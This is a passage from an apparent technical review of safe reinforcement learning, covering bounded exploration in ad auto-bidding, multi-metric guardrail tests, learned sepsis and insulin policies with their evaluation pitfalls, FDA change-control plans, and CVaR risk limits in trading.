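The permitted width depends on how fast the day's value can change with a bid. Suppose that raising one bid by one unit wins at most $k$ extra impressions. Each is worth at most $v$ and costs at most $p$, which leaves less money for later. If one unit of budget changes later value by at most $m$, the day's value changes by at most

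$$L = k\,(v+\gamma m p)$$

per unit of bid, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Exploring for $n$ consecutive steps from step $t_1$ then changes the expected value $V$ by at most

$$|V_{\text{explore}}-V_{\text{deployed}}| \le \xi\,\gamma^{t_1}L\,n$$

To keep the loss within $\epsilon$, the system needs $\xi \le \epsilon/(\gamma^{t_1}Ln)$. For example, if the deployed policy yields a value of 1,000 a day, a 5 per cent limit permits a loss of 50. With $L$ at 25 and no discounting, bids can vary by 0.1 either way if the system explores for 20 steps, or by 0.05 if it explores for 40.

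The bound assumes that value never jumps when a bid or a budget changes slightly. Mou and colleagues argue that a stable market has no such jumps, since otherwise a tiny raise could win an advertiser many more impressions. But if a large rival offers the same price for thousands of similar impressions, a bid just above that price wins them all at once. The assumption as written doesn't rule out this case, because it limits how many impressions a given bid can win, while the proof needs a limit on the extra impressions from a higher bid. The proof also relies on a linear approximation of the budget's effect, so the guarantee is less exact than the formula suggests.

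In practice, the platform doesn't know $k$ or $m$. Mou and colleagues set $\xi$ to 0.5 in simulation and 0.1 on the live platform. Within the band, their system favours bids that the policy in training rates highly. In a live test with 1,300 advertisers, this exploration yielded 1.83 per cent less value than the deployed policy, while plain random noise yielded 3.32 per cent less. Both average losses were within the 5 per cent limit, but some advertisers may have lost more than 5 per cent.

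Over four weeks in spring 2022, the team collected data from 10,000 advertisers on Alibaba's Taobao site and tested the resulting policies on 1,500. The first policy, trained only on records of the deployed policy, outperformed one trained in the simulator by 3.20 per cent. After three rounds of live exploration, the lead was 3.75 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from existing records, and live exploration added about half a percentage point.

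Even that addition is uncertain. In separate tests against the deployed policy, the lead was 3.21 per cent before exploration but below 1 per cent after each later round, which is hard to reconcile with steady progress. Chance in training also affected the results. When the team trained policies from ten random starting points, live results ranged from −0.53 to +3.01 per cent.

### SEAS: deciding before each bid

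A fixed band blocks good departures from the deployed bid as well as bad ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, make this objection and add that nobody can determine the right width. Their method, SEAS (Safe Exploration by Adaptive Action Selection), chooses between an exploratory and a safe bid at each step. It takes the exploratory bid $a_t$ only if

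$$\sum_{u<t} r_u + Q(s_t,a_t) \ge (1-\epsilon)J_s$$

The sum is the value won so far that day. $Q$ is the expected value from now on if the system makes the exploratory bid and then follows a safe policy, and $J_s$ is the safe policy's expected value for a whole day. If several safe policies are available, SEAS uses the one with the highest $Q$.

If the safe policy wins 100 a day and the allowed shortfall is 5 per cent, the required total is 95. A campaign that has won 52 by noon can try a bid whose predicted value for the rest of the day is 44, because the total would be 96. If the prediction is 42, the total would be 94, so SEAS makes the safe bid instead. The more a campaign has won by noon, the lower the predicted value a trial bid needs in the afternoon.

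Li and colleagues present a proof that the expected value of a day never falls below the required total, provided the predictions do not overestimate. But the theorem fails when rewards are random, as they are in auctions. For example, suppose a day has two bids and a required total of 0.9, and a safe bid always earns 0.5. The first exploratory bid earns 0 or 0.8 with equal chance. With a safe bid second, the predicted total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so SEAS permits the exploratory bid. The second exploratory bid always earns 0.1. If the first earned 0.8, SEAS permits the second too, and the day ends at 0.9. If the first earned 0, SEAS makes the safe bid and the day ends at 0.5. The expected total is therefore 0.7, below the required 0.9.

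The error arises because SEAS runs further trials after good luck but cannot recover from bad luck. A rule that adds up expected losses instead of actual rewards, like the one Xu and colleagues use for patients, would rule out the second trial because that trial's expected loss alone is 0.4.

In simulation, SEAS stayed within its limits. With a permitted loss of 20 per cent, exploration lost about 4 per cent, and with limits of 10 per cent or less, it slightly outperformed the safe policy. At a 5 per cent limit, a policy trained on data from SEAS earned 10.9 per cent more than the starting policy. The gain was 3.3 per cent with a fixed band and 15.2 per cent with no safety limit.

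The system also explores more consistently. It alters the policy's parameters slightly at the start of the day and keeps them fixed, so one campaign may bid a little high all day and another a little low. Random changes to individual bids are less informative because the policy follows a high bid with lower ones to spend its budget evenly.

On Alibaba's platform, 20,000 campaigns collected data for one day in each round. Li and colleagues then compared each new policy with a fixed one that had learned from existing records. The new policies' lead grew from 1.82 per cent after the first round to 3.59 per cent after the fourth. This is nearly a direct comparison of past data with live exploration, but the new and fixed policies used different learning algorithms. They also report the value lost to exploration only in simulation, so the loss across the 20,000 campaigns is unknown.

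### Better tests for small effects and several metrics

Newer methods need less data to prove an improvement, at least when each decision stands alone. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that treat everyone who scores above a cutoff, such as sending a coupon only to customers who are likely to respond. High Confidence Policy Improvement compares a new policy with an estimate of the baseline's performance and ignores the error in that estimate. CSPI-MT estimates the difference between the two policies directly. If the current cutoff is 0.5 and the proposed one is 0.6, the policies differ only for customers with scores in between, so noise in other customers' purchases doesn't affect the estimate.

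CSPI-MT also tests several cutoffs at once, with a margin that accounts for the greater chance that one of them passes by luck. Cutoffs of 0.60 and 0.61 treat almost everyone the same, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, and the margin can be narrower than for unrelated policies. On synthetic data and records from French job-search counselling, the method found real improvements more often than existing methods did, especially when effects were small relative to the noise. The guarantee on its error rate holds only in the limit of an infinitely large sample.

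Companies often have more than one metric to protect. One that sends text messages may want more users to return without a large increase in messaging costs. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, call the metric to improve the goal and the protected ones guardrails. Their algorithm aims to improve the goal while ensuring that

$$\Pr\big(V_j(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge (1+w_j)\,V_j(\pi_{\text{baseline}})\ \text{ for every guardrail } j\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

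where $V_j$ is the average of metric $j$, with higher values better. A weight $w_j$ of −0.02 tolerates a 2 per cent fall, and a weight of zero tolerates none. The goal can itself be a guardrail.

Protecting more metrics costs surprisingly little. When a test covers many policies and guardrails, the main part of SNPL's strictest margin grows only with the square root of a logarithm of their number. At a 5 per cent error rate with 1,000 policies, going from one guardrail to five widens that part by about 8 per cent. Going from one policy to 1,000 with a single guardrail widens it by about 74 per cent, so most of the cost comes from the search. (A candidate must still pass every guardrail, and a noisy metric can block it.)

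SNPL chooses candidate policies in a way that depends very little on any single record. Lucky records therefore can't affect the choice much, so the algorithm can search and test on the same data with only a small correction. The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. On real data about text messages, SNPL detected safe improvements up to 300 per cent more often than other methods, and its policies gained up to 150 per cent more.

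Those are the best cases. The method also assumes that earlier messages do not affect a customer's later state, which is false if a shop's generous coupons today make tomorrow's coupons less effective. A marketer using SNPL can therefore protect several short-term metrics but cannot prove a gain in lifetime value of the kind Adobe studied.

### When customers and prices change

A confidence bound accounts for the error from a finite sample, but not for later changes in the customers. Suppose a new discount rule earns 30 cents more per email from bargain hunters and 10 cents less from everyone else. In November, when bargain hunters make up 40 per cent of customers, it gains an average of 6 cents per email. In January, when they make up 20 per cent, it loses 2 cents. More November records would increase confidence in the November gain without revealing the January loss. CSPI-MT and SNPL both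 assume that all records come from one unchanging population.

Analysts can adapt off-policy evaluation to some of these changes. If the records identify bargain hunters, analysts can reweight the November data to January's expected mix, which correctly predicts the 2-cent loss. This works only if each group keeps behaving as before. If behaviour is changing over time, they can estimate the policy's value for each past week and extend the trend, but each estimate then uses fewer records, and the trend may not continue.

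CSPI-MT compares two policies on the same records, which also cancels out the effect of changes that influence both equally. If January sales fall by 30 per cent under either policy, the better policy still earns more, although it may miss a fixed target based on November revenue.

Live exploration has the same difficulty when its predictions are out of date. If traffic suddenly falls by 20 per cent, even the safe policy cannot earn 95 per cent of its old value. In the morning, before the shortfall is visible, SEAS still predicts a normal day and permits trials. But live exploration keeps producing new records, from which the system can learn about the change.

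On an advertising platform, the new policy can change prices. A test with 1,500 advertisers may hardly affect prices, but giving the same policy to every advertiser could change them, so success in a small live test does not guarantee success after a full launch. The simulations by Mou and colleagues and Li and colleagues do not address this, because one advertiser learns while all the others keep fixed policies.

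A live test can keep some customers on the old policy, as the home-decor retailer's did. The test then doesn't depend on last season's sales, because seasonal changes affect customers on both the old and new policies. The new policy's advantage could still disappear after the test.

### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start from one deployed policy with a little recorded randomness and randomly divide customers or advertisers into three groups. The first group would keep the deployed policy. In the second, the company could change the policy only when the new version passed a test on past records. In the third, the company would explore live, with a permitted loss of, say, 5 per cent.

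The main result would be the total value each group earned over the whole period, including losses from exploration and recorded randomness. The company should also count how many harmful policies each method deployed and measure the losses of the worst-affected advertisers. The experiment would need to run through a change of season. On an advertising platform, the groups would need separate auctions so that one group's bids did not affect another's prices.

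The Alibaba figures give a rough idea of how long the gains from live exploration must last to make up for its losses. Exploration reduced value by 1.83 per cent and added about 0.55 percentage points to the learned policy's lead. If those figures held generally, it would take 3.3 advertiser-days of better bidding to recover the loss from one advertiser exploring for a day. When 10,000 advertisers explore for the benefit of 100,000, recovery takes about eight hours per day of exploration. A small shop that has to experiment on all its customers would need more than three days for each day of exploration.

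## Is current medical care a baseline that protects each patient?

A guarantee in medicine has to protect each patient, because one patient's recovery can't make up for another's injury. A baseline can provide that protection only under two conditions, both of which often fail. Researchers must be able to identify and measure current care, and staying close to it on average must also keep each patient close to it.

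Much of the research concerns sepsis, the reaction to infection that Xu and colleagues simulated. Sepsis affects nearly 50 million people a year and contributes to a fifth of all deaths, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025).

### Does anyone know the current policy?

Doctors treat low blood pressure in sepsis patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). International guidelines recommend norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and vasopressin as the second. The guidelines set no evidence-based threshold for adding vasopressin, and Peltan and colleagues report that practice varies substantially. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is also still in dispute.

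A hospital's baseline is a mixture of many doctors' habits. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) examined a group of similar patient records in which the most common treatment accounted for only 161 of the doctors' 632 treatment decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested a rule that always gives the doctors' most common treatment. On average, only 167 of 3,855 patients had received exactly that treatment throughout their stay.

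A hospital can count how many patients die under current care, but it can't write down the rule that doctors follow. A live system can still return to the baseline by handing the decision back to the doctors on duty. But importance weighting divides by the probability that doctors would have chosen each treatment, which analysts have to estimate from records that omit some of the doctors' reasons.

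### Reasons missing from the records

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half of them look much sicker to the doctor at the bedside. Doctors give a drug to 80 per cent of the sicker half and 20 per cent of the others.

| Patients | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker than the records show | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Less sick | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
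| All | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug reduces deaths in both halves, yet patients who received it died almost twice as often. From these records, off-policy evaluation would predict that 18 per cent of patients would die if doctors never gave the drug, compared with 25.8 per cent now, but 30 per cent would actually die. More records would only narrow the confidence bound around the wrong estimate. SPIBB's threshold doesn't help either, because each choice already appears 500 times.

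Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar error in real sepsis records. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat most of these patients aggressively and many die, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors rarely try, might work better. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation in which off-policy evaluation overestimated how well a learned sepsis policy would do. The policy performed poorly when researchers ran it.

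An algorithm can lose even recorded information when it sorts patients into groups. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a treatment for each. When they repeated the sorting four times from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that grouping dissimilar patients can also bias the learned policy towards inaction.

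No statistical test can prove that the records contain every important reason for clinicians' treatment choices. Researchers have to ask clinicians what they look at and whether the hospital writes it down.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known attempt to improve on doctors' sepsis treatment is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor. During training, it gained 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died.

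The estimates favoured the AI Clinician over the doctors. But when Jeter and colleagues applied the same kind of evaluation to a policy of giving no drugs, that policy usually beat the doctors too. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the comparison was unfair, because evaluating a no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug and leaves only the healthiest. They argued that their own system did not benefit from this effect, because a strong bias would have made it mostly recommend no drugs, whereas on average it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

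That reply explains the no-drug result, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician's own estimate is sound. The evaluation scores any fixed policy on the patients whose treatment happened to match it, and those patients can be unusual even if the policy recommends high doses. Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, measured this effect for a similar learned policy. On average, only 25 of 3,855 patients matched. The matching patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Such a small and unusual group provides little evidence about other patients.

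Predicting results with a model of patients' progress avoids the need for matches but can be far too optimistic. If a share $m$ of patients die and the average stay is $T$ blocks, a policy's value is roughly

$$V \approx 100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.95. With 21 per cent mortality and 13 blocks, the doctors' policy is worth about 30. If nobody died, it would be worth about 51. The model gave the learned policy about 70, which would require no deaths at all and stays about half as long.

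Researchers also used a simpler check, plotting mortality against the difference between the doses patients received and the doses a policy recommends. Patients whose doses were close to the recommendation died least, but this is not good evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape of curve for random treatment and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and this alone can produce the curve.

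In the AI Clinician's defence, Komorowski and colleagues report that its model predicts 22.47 per cent mortality under the doctors' own treatments, close to the actual 22.5 per cent. This shows that the model fits current care, but it doesn't show that the model can predict the results of different care. They also restricted the system to treatments that doctors gave relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the doctors' choices matched its recommendation.

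Ji and colleagues nevertheless found 15 states in their replication where doctors had chosen the recommended treatment in at most 1 per cent of decisions. In one of these states, doctors had chosen it in six of 632 decisions. The patients' measurements were mostly normal, and the doctors' most common choice was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose. One of these patients was recovering well from heart surgery, and restarting vasopressors would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. In some simulated continuations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, which is clinically implausible.

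Ji and colleagues deliberately looked for extreme cases, so their examples reveal faults in the model but not how common those faults are. The evidence does not establish whether the AI Clinician would reduce or increase deaths. Komorowski and colleagues describe it as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and call for prospective tests, which follow patients after the system starts making recommendations.

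Past records can still support narrower claims. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have often given and policies close to current practice. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* classifies treatments as accepted, rejected or unobserved, so doctors can see where the records lack evidence.

### When most patients gain and some lose

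A correct estimate of the average can still hide harm. Suppose a new policy raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points for 90 per cent of patients and lowers it by 10 points for the rest. The average change is

$$0.9\times 2 - 0.1\times 10 = 0.8 \text{ points}$$

Among 10,000 patients, 180 more survive in the larger group and 100 more die in the smaller one, so 80 more survive overall. The policy is therefore better than the baseline on average, and more data make it more likely to pass any test that requires it to be no worse on average.

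A trial large enough to detect the average gain would also reveal the harm to the smaller group, provided that researchers analysed that group separately. With 70 per cent survival under current care, a randomised trial needs about 7,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 10-point loss in the smaller group. Detecting the 0.8-point average gain takes about 100,000.

It may be unclear which group of patients to analyse. Patients could differ in an unmeasured genetic trait, or in a combination of age and illness that nobody thought to check. Testing hundreds of possible groups produces some apparent differences that are due to chance. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, also warns that similar results across groups are not evidence of equal benefit when those results are uncertain.

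Even a guarantee for every known group covers only the average outcome in each group. No sepsis patient receives both the current treatment and the new policy's treatment for the same illness, so nobody can observe whether the new policy helped or harmed that person. A limit on the expected loss in each episode also applies only to an average if the algorithm calculates the expectation from an incomplete description of the patient.

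### Letting doctors define the harm

A doctor can at least name the outcomes that a new policy must not make more common. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presents Seldonian algorithms for this purpose. They generalise High Confidence Policy Improvement, in which only a fall in reward counts as harm.

The user supplies a measure of harm $h(H)$ for the record $H$ of one episode. It can be as simple as 1 if a bad outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The algorithm then ensures that

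$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[h(H)\mid\pi_{\text{new}}] \le \mathbb{E}[h(H)\mid\pi_b]\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\pi_b$ is the current policy and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error. Users can add several limits, each with its own measure and error rate. If no candidate passes, the current policy stays in place. A doctor who suspected harm to the smaller group in the survival example could make deaths in that group a separate measure, and the algorithm would then be unlikely to approve the policy. It offers no protection against a harm that nobody has defined.

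Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on simulated people with type 1 diabetes, who have to inject insulin before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. A policy calculates the dose for each meal, and an episode lasts one day. They measured harm by the amount of low blood sugar, with especially large penalties for dangerous levels.

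A standard learning algorithm was also penalized for low blood sugar, but it often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. It used Student's t-test, so its guarantee is only approximate.

The experiment needed so little data partly because the simulation drew a dosing rule at random from a chosen range each day and used it for the whole day. The importance weight for each day is therefore a single ratio instead of a product over all the decisions. The random draw also removes the problem of missing reasons, because the rule doesn't depend on the patient's condition. With real patients, someone would have to vary their insulin deliberately, so this evidence would come from a cautious experiment rather than ordinary records.

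Diabetes also allows a more personal guarantee than sepsis does. The same person makes similar decisions every day, so a few months of records can show what happens to that person under different rules. A sepsis patient's treatment may be over in days, so the evidence has to come from other patients.

### What trials with patients have found

Zhao finds that most healthcare research on reinforcement learning develops policies from past records, with few prospective tests. A large estimated gain therefore often comes from a study in which no patient received the new treatment.

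The 2025 Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS) study, for example, used reinforcement learning on past records to decide when to add vasopressin. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the study's policy added the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, considers the estimated reduction in deaths larger than expected. In pooled randomised trials, patients given vasopressin or similar drugs had 0.95 times the risk of death of other patients, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 1.04, so there may be no benefit. Better timing could explain the larger effect, but so could records that omit doctors' reasons for their treatment decisions.

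*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents an insulin policy that also relied on recorded cases and clinicians' reviews. The policy's estimated reward was 1.29 points higher than the clinicians' in the first test, but only 0.39 points higher in external data.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* tested a learned insulin policy in 16 patients. Their mean daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had severe low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much glucose would have fallen under doctors' usual dosing. It was also so small that a complication affecting as many as 17 per cent of patients could, by chance, have appeared in none of the 16.

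Online learning has gone furthest where a bad decision does little harm. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a registered trial of Oralytics, a phone app that sends people messages to encourage toothbrushing. Twice a day, before the usual brushing times, the algorithm decides whether to send a message. The team had earlier records from 32 users, but none of them had received any messages (*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, 2022). The system had to explore because those records showed how people ordinarily brushed, but not whether a message would help.

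The researchers first ran a pilot with ten people in spring 2023. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the main trial began that autumn, with 70 participants taking part for 70 days each. About five people joined every two weeks. With two decisions per participant per day, the design allows 9,800 decisions in total. The team also developed an automatic system to monitor the algorithm. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025. The deployment shows that a clinical trial can include a policy that changes as it learns, but the risk from sending an unwanted message is very different from the risk of giving an unwanted drug.

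Trials of treatment advice also have to include the doctors, who can accept, change or ignore a recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined critical care physicians' choices on patient cases. It distinguished between plans mentioned in the advice, neighbouring doses and other plans, because advice can influence doctors who don't follow it exactly. A hospital that tests only the algorithm's recommendations therefore doesn't know what treatment its patients will receive.

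### Approving a device that changes

Medical-device regulators face a related problem when software changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers describe future changes in their first application, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

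A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a later version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's reminder that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

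Such a plan suits a policy that learns in rounds, with the device using one fixed version while the manufacturer collects data for the next. The manufacturer could specify which doses may change, how much evidence a new version needs, and which harms would block its release. Learning after every patient is harder to fit into a plan, because the manufacturer would have to justify in advance every policy the algorithm might produce. A mathematical guarantee could help justify them, but only if its assumptions hold in the hospital.

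The main argument for freezing a policy before use is that researchers can test the same policy that patients will receive. If a system changes every week during a 50-week trial with 2,000 patients, each version treats about 40 people, which is too few to measure a change in mortality. The last version may also behave differently from the earlier versions that treated most of the participants. Doctors are more likely to learn the weaknesses of a fixed policy, and investigators can reproduce the recommendation that preceded an injury.

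A trial can instead evaluate the whole learning procedure, as Oralytics does with its messages. The result then applies to the procedure under similar conditions, not to the last policy it produces. For treatments that can kill, the option of such a trial seems a weak reason to change the policy during use, because a hospital can keep the policy fixed while collecting the same records, then update it after review.

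A frozen policy can become unsafe over time because patients, staffing and standards of care change, and because the policy itself influences the data that the hospital collects. Zhao recommends monitoring doctors' overrides and outcomes for separate groups, and reviewing the policy, returning to an earlier version or running a new trial when conditions change materially.

### Exploring when current care is poor

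A baseline guarantee is least attractive when many patients do badly under the baseline. Peltan and colleagues put mortality in septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, at 30 to 40 per cent. If a better treatment could save ten more people in every 100, a rule that kept doctors close to current practice would lead to ten avoidable deaths per 100 patients for as long as it delayed the change.

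Current practice also exposes patients to a kind of experiment, since whether someone receives vasopressin early may depend on the hospital or the doctor on duty. Doctors learn little from the results because nobody assigns the treatment at random. Randomising patients between two accepted treatments would add little risk and produce much better evidence. Gottesman and colleagues argue that it is unethical to ignore data that could improve patients' health, and the same reasoning supports collecting data that can show which treatment works better.

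Poor results under current care don't show that an untested alternative is better. Komorowski and colleagues cite evidence that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival. A patient in shock may also be unable to consent to an experiment that would mainly benefit future patients. Zhao accepts rapid randomisation for some phone messages but considers it unethical for high-risk treatments.

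Exploration is best justified among treatments that informed doctors already use, when they disagree about which is better. Outside that range, researchers first need other evidence, such as laboratory work or small, closely supervised trials. A hospital with worse results than its neighbours should not use its own practice as the baseline. If a proven treatment exists elsewhere, patients should get at least that, and the baseline should rise whenever the evidence improves.

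The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) trial shows how researchers can explore within usual care. It compares adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute with waiting until it reaches 0.4. Both thresholds lie within current practice, and doctors may depart from them for any patient. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between the two strategies every month in random order, and an independent board reviews safety every six months. Neither strategy is a learned policy, but a clear result would help doctors judge whether OVISS was right to favour earlier treatment.

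### Trials that would settle the question

Insulin dosing is the best place to test whether a guarantee protects individuals. Researchers could use each participant's records to derive a personal dosing policy that passes a Seldonian test for low blood sugar. Under medical supervision, they would then alternate at random between the old and new policies for several months and measure low blood sugar under each. If the permitted error rate is 5 per cent, about 60 independent policies with no real failures would be good evidence that the method meets it. Some participants would appear to do worse on the new policy by chance, so the trial would have to follow each one long enough to distinguish a real increase in low blood sugar from ordinary variation.

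A sepsis trial would need to be much larger, and it could protect only groups of patients. Hospitals could switch in random order between usual care, a frozen policy that had passed a test on past records, and a policy that keeps learning during the trial with a limit on expected harm in every episode. Gaps between the periods would reduce the influence of one policy's advice on decisions under the next. Doctors could override any recommendation. Researchers would compare 28-day mortality and choose in advance which patient groups and complications to check separately. They would also compare the results with the lower bounds calculated beforehand. Results below a bound would suggest that the records left out some reasons for treatment or that care had changed.

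VASSPR's planners expected 2,050 patients and designed the trial to detect a fall in mortality from 33 to 27.6 per cent. At that size, a comparison of two equally good policies could usually rule out an increase of about five deaths per 100 patients, but not a smaller one. Ruling out two extra deaths per 100 would take nearly 7,000 patients under each policy, before allowing for similarities between patients in the same hospital. Doing the same for a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take a trial ten times larger.

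## Is average performance the right thing to guard in finance?

In trading, unlike in medicine, a gain in one case can offset a loss in another, so a guarantee on average performance seems to suit finance better. But it works only as long as the firm survives its losses. A bankrupt firm cannot keep trading until its average recovers, and the average can look good for years before a loss bankrupts the firm.

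### What finance uses as a baseline

A pension fund that sells a million shares at once drives down the price it receives, so traders split large orders into small ones. A common baseline is the time-weighted average price (TWAP) schedule, which sells the same number of shares in each interval. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) describes it as a standard algorithm at banks and hedge funds. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025), TWAP is optimal if each trade moves the price in proportion to its size and the price otherwise moves randomly with constant volatility. A learned schedule can beat TWAP only where these assumptions fail, for example if prices tend to recover while the seller pauses.

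A bank that sells options has a different baseline. If it has promised to sell a share at a fixed price whenever the buyer asks, it loses money when the share price rises. It can hedge by holding some of the shares, using the Black–Scholes model to calculate how many. Lenders and tax offices follow written rules for approving loans or pursuing debts, and fund managers compare themselves with a market index.

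A fund that tracks an index perfectly loses 30 per cent of its investors' money when the index falls by 30 per cent, so matching the index does not prevent losses. In such a year, even the index would violate the usual performance constraint if reward were measured as profit. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, a fund that starts with 100 dollars must earn at least 0.9 × (−30) = −27 dollars, but the index earns −30. Measuring wealth instead of profit avoids this problem. The index turns 100 dollars into 70, so the fund must end with at least 0.9 × 70 = 63 dollars, which permits a loss of 37 per cent.

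### A good average with a bad tail

Suppose a baseline earns 1 a day. An alternative earns 1.5 on 99 per cent of days and loses 40 on the rest. Its average is

$$0.99\times 1.5 - 0.01\times 40 = 1.085$$

The alternative therefore passes any performance constraint based on expected reward, even one that allows no drop below the baseline. On its worst 1 per cent of days, it loses 40. A firm that starts with a reserve of 30 could never go bankrupt under the baseline, but under the alternative it goes bankrupt if the first bad day comes within a week, which has a probability of about 7 per cent.

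Banks often describe such risks by value at risk (VaR), the loss that a strategy does not exceed on a stated share of days. VaR misses the risk entirely here, because the alternative gains 1.5 on 99 per cent of days. Its VaR at that level is therefore a gain of 1.5, and would be the same if the alternative lost 4,000 on each bad day instead of 40.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over a stated worst fraction of cases, so it takes account of how large the rare losses are. If $Z$ is the loss and $q$ the worst fraction,

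$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The minimum occurs when the threshold $\nu$ equals the VaR. For the worst 5 per cent of days in the example, $\nu$ is −1.5 (a gain), and the formula gives $-1.5 + 20\times 0.01\times 41.5 = 6.8$. This is the average loss over one day that loses 40 and four that gain 1.5. The choice of $q$ can change the decision. A firm that can bear a loss of 10 would accept the alternative if it looked at the worst 5 per cent of days, but reject it if it looked at the worst 1 per cent, where the average loss is 40.

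### Learning under a limit on the worst cases

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, replace the limit on average harm in a constrained MDP with a limit on CVaR. Their algorithm is a Lagrangian method that puts a price $\lambda$ on tail losses:

1. It simulates many episodes with the current policy and records the total loss of each.
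2. It raises the threshold $\nu$ if more than a fraction $q$ of episodes lose at least that much, and lowers it if fewer do.
3. It changes the policy to reduce the average cost plus $\lambda/q$ times the average loss above the threshold.
4. It raises the price if the estimated CVaR is over the limit, and lowers it otherwise.

The threshold adjusts fastest and the penalty weight slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy then converges to one that no small change can improve. The proof does not limit losses during training, so the policy should be trained in a simulator.

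Under a CVaR limit, the policy's choice of action must also depend on how much has already been lost. A trader close to the threshold should act differently from one who has lost nothing, even if prices are the same. Other versions of the algorithm, called actor-critic methods, update the policy after every step and add the running total of losses to the state. This makes the problem an ordinary MDP again, with a larger state space.

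In the first of two case studies, a buyer has up to 20 steps to purchase some goods. The price starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. Waiting costs 0.1 a step. With costs turned into rewards, this is the standard problem of when to exercise an American option. The limit on the average of the worst 5 per cent of costs was 3. The table gives results from 10,000 simulated purchases per policy.

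| Method | Average cost | VaR | CVaR (average of the worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode updates, no risk limit | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Whole-episode updates, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no risk limit | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, VaR limit | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

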